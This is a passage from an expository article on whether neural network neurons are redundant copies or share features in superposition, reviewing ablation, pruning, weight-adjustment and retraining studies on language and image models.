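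Some models have no such backup. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single coordinate made LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, repeat itself endlessly, whatever the prompt. Such models fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The paper compares the coordinate to a constant that the network has learned to depend on. If so, replacing it with its mean should do little harm, unlike setting it to zero. By contrast, removing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly.

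A weight's size alone doesn't show whether it is critical to a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a few individual weights badly damaged OLMo models, while zeroing the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B-it was harmless.

Qin and colleagues ran a test more relevant to superposition by removing actual MLP neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the ten highest-ranked neurons raised perplexity from 18 to 74, but zeroing the top 100 raised it only to 78. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons raised it to 113 on average, with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 draws. Since perplexity started at 18, such a wide spread suggests that most draws did moderate damage and a few happened to include something essential. A network can therefore have a few essential neurons among many that seem dispensable.

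Some parts of a model can also lose more neurons than others. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested a model that describes images. The researchers had to remove 20,000 neurons, or 8.4%, from the part that processes the image before the model's descriptions of dogs matched the pictures about 30% less well. In the small module that passes the result to the language model, removing 70 neurons, or 0.8%, was enough.

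### A test with whole clusters

The experiments behind the asterisks mostly concern single neurons or groups chosen for their effect. The evidence for copies comes from the six "an" neurons in Llama and from Qin and colleagues' critical units. The evidence for repair comes from the self-repair studies, the evidence for sharing from Zhou and colleagues' dropout experiment, and the evidence for irrelevance to the task from the French neuron. None of these studies removed a group because its members were correlated within a layer, although clustering studies count that kind of similarity as redundancy.

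A direct test would start by clustering the hidden neurons of one MLP by correlation. For each cluster, researchers would remove one neuron, then all but one, then all of them. They would compare each result with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons with similar activity and output weight. Replacing activations with their means rather than zero would avoid the collapse caused by removing a large constant.

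The researchers would need to score each feature separately. A sparse autoencoder could supply estimated features, with each token labeled from the intact model's activations so that deleting neurons can't change the labels. Each feature's score would be the rise in loss on the tokens where it is active. Collecting 1,000 examples of a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would take about 10 million tokens of text. Retraining a probe for each feature after the deletion would show whether the information was gone or was still present but the network's fixed weights could no longer use it.

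Because sparse autoencoders are unreliable, the test should also include a network with known features, such as the dense MLP that Korznikov and colleagues trained to imitate a sparse one. Researchers could then check whether removing a cluster from the dense layer damages a few of the sparse model's features badly or many of them slightly.

To detect repair, researchers would run each ablation twice, once normally and once with every later component's output held at its value from the unablated model. If later components repair the damage, the damage should be larger when their outputs are held fixed.

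The most informative result would be a mixed one, in which removing all but one neuron of a cluster leaves common features intact but destroys dozens of rare ones, which retrained probes can't recover. Real neurons would then resemble the constructed pair with a shared signal and private features, in that they would be redundant only for what they share.

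## What does pruning remove?

Most pruning methods remove the neurons that contribute least to a layer's output, whether or not other neurons duplicate them. The success of pruning therefore doesn't by itself show that networks are full of duplicates. Because pruning is permanent, researchers can also adjust the later layers to the neurons that remain.

### Scoring neurons

A typical method runs the model on a small sample of text, called the calibration set, and gives each MLP neuron a score. It then deletes the lowest-scoring neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves an ordinary model with narrower MLPs. Some researchers stop there and others retrain the result. One widely used score is adapted from Wanda, a method originally designed for removing individual weights:

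score = size of the neuron's output weights × √(mean squared activation)

*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning* (Jing, Kang et al., 2026) measures the size of a neuron's weights by their average absolute value. *ReCal* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) uses the length of the weight vector instead. Both versions estimate how much the layer's output would change without the neuron.

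The score doesn't account for copies. If two identical neurons are very active, both score highly and both stay. Finding copies requires comparing neurons with each other. *DOTResize* (2025) does this, and merges similar neurons within a layer instead of deleting them.

The score also gives little weight to rare activity. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 3 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise, while neuron B always has an activation of 0.1. The root-mean-square activation is 0.03 for A and 0.1 for B. If their output weights are the same size, the method deletes A first, although A contributes 30 times as much as B on the token where it fires.

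Pruning individual weights or whole layers gives less evidence about redundancy within a layer. A model that loses half its weights can still have all its neurons, each with fewer connections. Removing whole layers tests for repetition across layers. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, compared two ways of removing about 1.5 billion parameters from the MLPs of Qwen3-14B. Average accuracy on two hard mathematics and science tests fell from 67% to 59% when they narrowed the MLPs, and to 9% when they deleted entire MLPs. Both versions lost about the same number of neurons, so the neurons this model can spare are spread across its layers.

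### What copies and sharing predict

If the removed neurons are exact copies of others, removing them should not degrade any feature, common or rare, once researchers adjust the later weights. If neurons share features, removing a few should do little damage on average, but the damage should grow steadily with the fraction removed, and rare features should disappear first.

Pruning should remove rare features first only if something besides sharing neurons puts them at a disadvantage. In the constructed layer of 768 neurons, removing random neurons weakens every feature by the same proportion, however often it is active. Scores like Wanda's may put rare features at a disadvantage by favoring frequent activity, and training may already have given them less capacity, which leaves them closer to failing. If rare features survive pruning well, that is therefore weaker evidence against sharing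 than it first appears.

Averages can't settle the matter because they weight each feature by how often it matters. If one feature decides the answer on each input, then

average damage = sum over features of (frequency × damage when the feature is present)

Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, and 1,000 of them each determine the answer on one input in 100,000. Together, those 1,000 account for 1% of inputs. If pruning destroys them and leaves the rest intact, the layer loses a tenth of its features, but accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, for example from 80% to 79%.

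### How many neurons can go?

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed between 5% and 35% of the MLP neurons from models specialized in mathematics or programming. They removed the neurons that were least active on the model's own task compared with reading comprehension and dialogue. The table shows accuracy for two models with 7 billion parameters, in percent:

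| MLP neurons removed | Mathematics | Mathematics, retrained | Programming | Programming, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | n/a | 85.4 | n/a |
| 10% | 92.2 | 92.6 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 88.3 | 65.9 | 78.1 |
| 30% | 68.7 | 80.6 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 73.8 | 43.3 | 68.3 |

Without retraining, removing the first 10% of neurons lowered the mathematics model's score by 2.3 points, the next 10% by another 6.5 and the next 10% by another 17. This fits the idea that features share neurons, since readouts fail increasingly often as the signal shrinks relative to the noise. It also fits the idea that some neurons are copies of others, if the method runs out of spare copies to remove. The same curve could also appear simply because the method removes the least useful neurons first.

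Accuracy also understates the damage. With 30% of its neurons removed, the mathematics model often still found the right answer, but it failed to stop or repeated itself endlessly in 99.7% of its outputs, compared with 0.45% before pruning.

When Siam and colleagues instead removed the roughly 10% of neurons most selective for the task, performance collapsed completely. This doesn't prove that those neurons had no copies, because exact copies have identical selectivity scores, and removing neurons in order of score deletes them together.

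The choice of neurons and calibration text can matter as much as the number of neurons removed. Jing and colleagues removed 22.9% of the MLP neurons in every layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, using the model's own reasoning as calibration text. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 49.5% to 35.5% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

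Jiang and colleagues removed neurons holding about 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters, compared with about 17% in Jing and colleagues' experiment. When they calibrated on questions alone, AIME accuracy fell from 61.4% to 2.2%. When they calibrated on the model's answers instead, giving more weight to the tokens that a first round of pruning had damaged most, accuracy was 25.7%. With activation-based scores, about 76% to 79% of the deleted neurons stayed the same, so changing less than a quarter of them made a large difference.

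The choice also mattered after retraining, when the model with the new list scored 48.5%, compared with 41.7% for the other. This is hard to explain if the removed neurons were copies, because retraining should have made the choice nearly irrelevant. The new method also lowered scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, in all eight comparisons of models and scores. Such trade-offs would make sense in a layer without spare copies, where protecting some features means giving up others.

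### Adjusting only the later weights

A more direct test for copies leaves the surviving neurons unchanged and adjusts only the weights that read them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, use linear regression to predict the removed neurons' activations from those of the remaining neurons. If B is the matrix of regression coefficients, the new outgoing weights are

new weights = weights of kept neurons + weights of removed neurons × B

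When the deleted neuron has an exact copy, this moves its outgoing weights to that copy. It also works when the neuron is the average of several others, a redundancy that pairwise correlations can miss.

Tang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, where they pruned attention heads as well as MLP neurons. With Wanda scores, perplexity on Wikipedia text was:

| Share removed | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
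|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.18 | 5.75 |
| 20% | 7.45 | 6.44 |
| 30% | 9.18 | 7.45 |
| 50% | 171.29 | 18.85 |

The adjustment recovered part of the loss, so the remaining components carried some of the missing information. But perplexity still rose steadily as pruning increased from 10% to 30%, whereas removing true copies would have left it unchanged.

In *CORP*, Zhang and Yang (2026) ran a similar test on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, removing only MLP neurons. After they removed 30% of them and adjusted the later weights, perplexity rose from 14.60 to 19.36. At least some of the removed neurons must have carried information that the others couldn't supply through a linear adjustment.

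Large image classifiers lose much less from pruning. Zhang and Yang removed half the MLP neurons from DeiT-Huge, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.1%. The accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, the smallest model in the family, fell from 72.0% to 55.4%. After 65% of the channels were removed from a convolutional network with ten classes, Tang and colleagues raised its accuracy from 17.6% to 84.8% by adjusting only the weights. Like the earlier studies of image classifiers, these results support the redundancy explanation for wide networks with narrow tasks.

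Even these networks need not contain many copies. In DeiT-Large, the adjustment recovered only 47% of what the removed MLP neurons had contributed, measured by its squared size. But removing half the MLP neurons lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Much of the unrecovered activity was apparently redundant in a task-specific sense, because it was unnecessary for classifying the photographs.

Merging neurons is another way to check whether they are copies. If a layer consists of groups of copies, averaging each group should work at least as well as keeping only some of the neurons. Tang and colleagues compared merging with pruning in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and adjusted the later weights in both cases. They found that the merged layers did worse, so the merged neurons were probably not copies, though better grouping might have found some.

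A failed adjustment is stronger evidence than a successful one because it shows that at least some of the removed neurons had no exact copies among those that remain. A successful adjustment is consistent with both copied neurons and shared features, since a linear readout, like a retrained probe, can sometimes recover shared features from the remaining neurons.

### What pruned models lose

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) offered an early way to look beyond average accuracy. It compares groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers and identifies the images for which the groups' most common predictions differ. Recent studies of language models report results separately for hard problems, less common languages and rare facts.

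#### Hard problems

Jing and colleagues divided MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by how long the models reasoned about them. The pruned model lost no accuracy on the shorter half, 3.2 points on the next 30% and 10.5 points on the longest 20%. Weighted by frequency, this gives

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 10.5 ≈ 3.1

which matches the drop in average accuracy from 92.9% to 89.8%. Most of that drop comes from a fifth of the problems.

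Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed 62% of the neurons from 14 of Qwen3-14B's 40 MLPs, about 22% of all its MLP neurons, without retraining. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and from 75.6% to 60.0% on the 2026 AIME. They had calibrated only on solutions to AIME problems, so unsuitable calibration text doesn't explain why accuracy fell more on AIME.

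Hard problems may depend on rarer features, which would favor sharing. But they also require longer answers, in which small errors can accumulate, so pruning could cause greater losses on hard problems even if rare features played no part. In Jing and colleagues' study, the intact model's reasoning averaged 386 tokens on GSM8K and 13,550 on AIME. Suppose pruning causes one fatal mistake per 40,000 tokens. Accuracy would then fall by about 1% on GSM8K and 29% on AIME, relative to the intact model. The actual relative losses were 2% and 28%. The same rate would predict a loss of 8% on MATH-500, where the actual loss was 3%, so this explanation is only rough.

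#### Less common languages

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions in nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. *M-Wanda* (2025) reports that weight pruning raised the perplexity of Llama models most in underrepresented languages, with a substantial increase as the share of weights removed rose from 45% to 50%. With half its weights removed, Llama 3B did no better than the intact Llama 1B, even though it still had more weights, so the removed weights must have contributed to its performance.

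These results fit the prediction that pruning removes rare features first, but the calibration text could also be responsible. A feature that is common in Swahili but absent from an English calibration set gets a low score, however useful it is. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) removed whole experts from mixture-of-experts models, whose MLPs consist of groups of neurons called experts, only a few of which process each token. It found significant differences between languages in nine of 40 comparisons, all to the disadvantage of languages other than English. Eight of the nine concerned one task, in which one of the possible mistakes couldn't occur in English answers. The calibration text could also have contributed, since it was at least 68% English.

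The lost answers are often still in the model. Wen and colleagues selected questions that the intact model could answer both in its own words and in multiple-choice form. The pruned model could answer 39% of the Swahili questions only in multiple-choice form, compared with 12% of the English ones. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth in the model's predictions. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the intact and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points.

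If only the pruned components had stored these answers, the model could not have recovered them so easily. The pattern better fits sharing, where pruning weakens a feature until a fixed readout produces a different answer. It also fits copies whose combined signal is too weak after some are removed. Because the researchers removed weights rather than neurons, the result doesn't show how functions are divided among neurons.

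#### Rare facts and features

Tests of factual recall seem to contradict the prediction that pruning removes rare features first. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on PopQA, a set of questions grouped by the popularity of their subjects. Before compression, the models did better on popular subjects, but after it they generally kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure ones. Removing 5% of a model's layers eliminated 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects, compared with 38% to 40% of those about more popular subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

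The comparison includes only facts that the intact model already knew. It knew relatively few obscure facts, and these may be ones it had learned unusually well or could guess from the question. The model would have answered questions about barely represented facts incorrectly even before compression, so the test couldn't measure their loss. The study tested removing weights, removing layers, and storing weights less precisely, but not removing MLP neurons. The result is evidence against a simple rule that rare knowledge is lost first, but it doesn't show that neurons have copies.

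Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report the same reversal for features. They trained sparse autoencoders on models before and after weight pruning and counted a latent as surviving if the second autoencoder contained a closely matching direction. When they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, but only 15% of the most frequent fifth did.

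Rare latents may seem to survive pruning better because of how the autoencoders were trained, not because of the language model. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, only 1% to 4% of the latents matched. When they compared an intact model with a lightly pruned one, apparently using the same starting point for both autoencoders, 50% to 80% matched. Much of that match probably comes from the shared starting point, since a pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself. Rare latents receive fewer updates during training, so they may have stayed closer to where they began. Repeating the comparison with different starting points would test this.

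### Why retraining makes copies harder to detect

A pruned model can recover through retraining even if none of the removed neurons duplicated another. Suppose each of 100 neurons represents one sparse feature. If half are removed, retraining could make the other 50 represent two features each. The narrower network might then work almost as well as the original because retraining created superposition, not because the original contained duplicates. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense student to imitate a sparse layer with an eighth as many neurons as that layer, which suggests that training can find such compact arrangements. Recovery after retraining therefore shows that the smaller width is enough, but it doesn't show what the removed neurons did.

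Retraining can also restore the tested ability at the expense of others. Siam and colleagues retrained their mathematics models on GSM8K's training problems and then tested them on GSM8K. After 35% of neurons were removed, retraining raised the score from 57.9% to 73.8%. This shows that the smaller model could relearn that kind of problem, but not that features unrelated to the problems came back.

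Incomplete recovery is also hard to interpret. Siam and colleagues retrained for only two passes through a small dataset and adjusted the weights through small add-on matrices, so more training might have closed the gap. Jiang and colleagues trained in two stages, first on the original model's answers and then on the pruned model's own answers with the original as a guide. The pruned Qwen3-8B still scored about 13 points below the original on AIME with the better selection of neurons.

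Retraining repaired much of the damage from pruning, but the remaining damage was concentrated on largely the same tokens. Jiang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each answer by how much pruning had changed the model's predictions. The most affected fifth accounted for about 82% of the total change. Retraining reduced the average change on these tokens, measured as KL divergence, from 2.11 to 0.63, but they still accounted for 69% of what remained. If the removed neurons had been copies of others, retraining should have restored these predictions easily. These tokens may depend on rare features, but they could also be points where several continuations were almost equally likely, so that a small disturbance changed the prediction.

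Comparing the surviving neurons before and after retraining would help separate the explanations. If the removed neurons were copies, the survivors could keep their old roles while later weights adjusted, but if retraining packed the features more tightly, many survivors would start responding to features they had not represented before. Accuracy tests can't detect this difference, because both networks could give the same answers.
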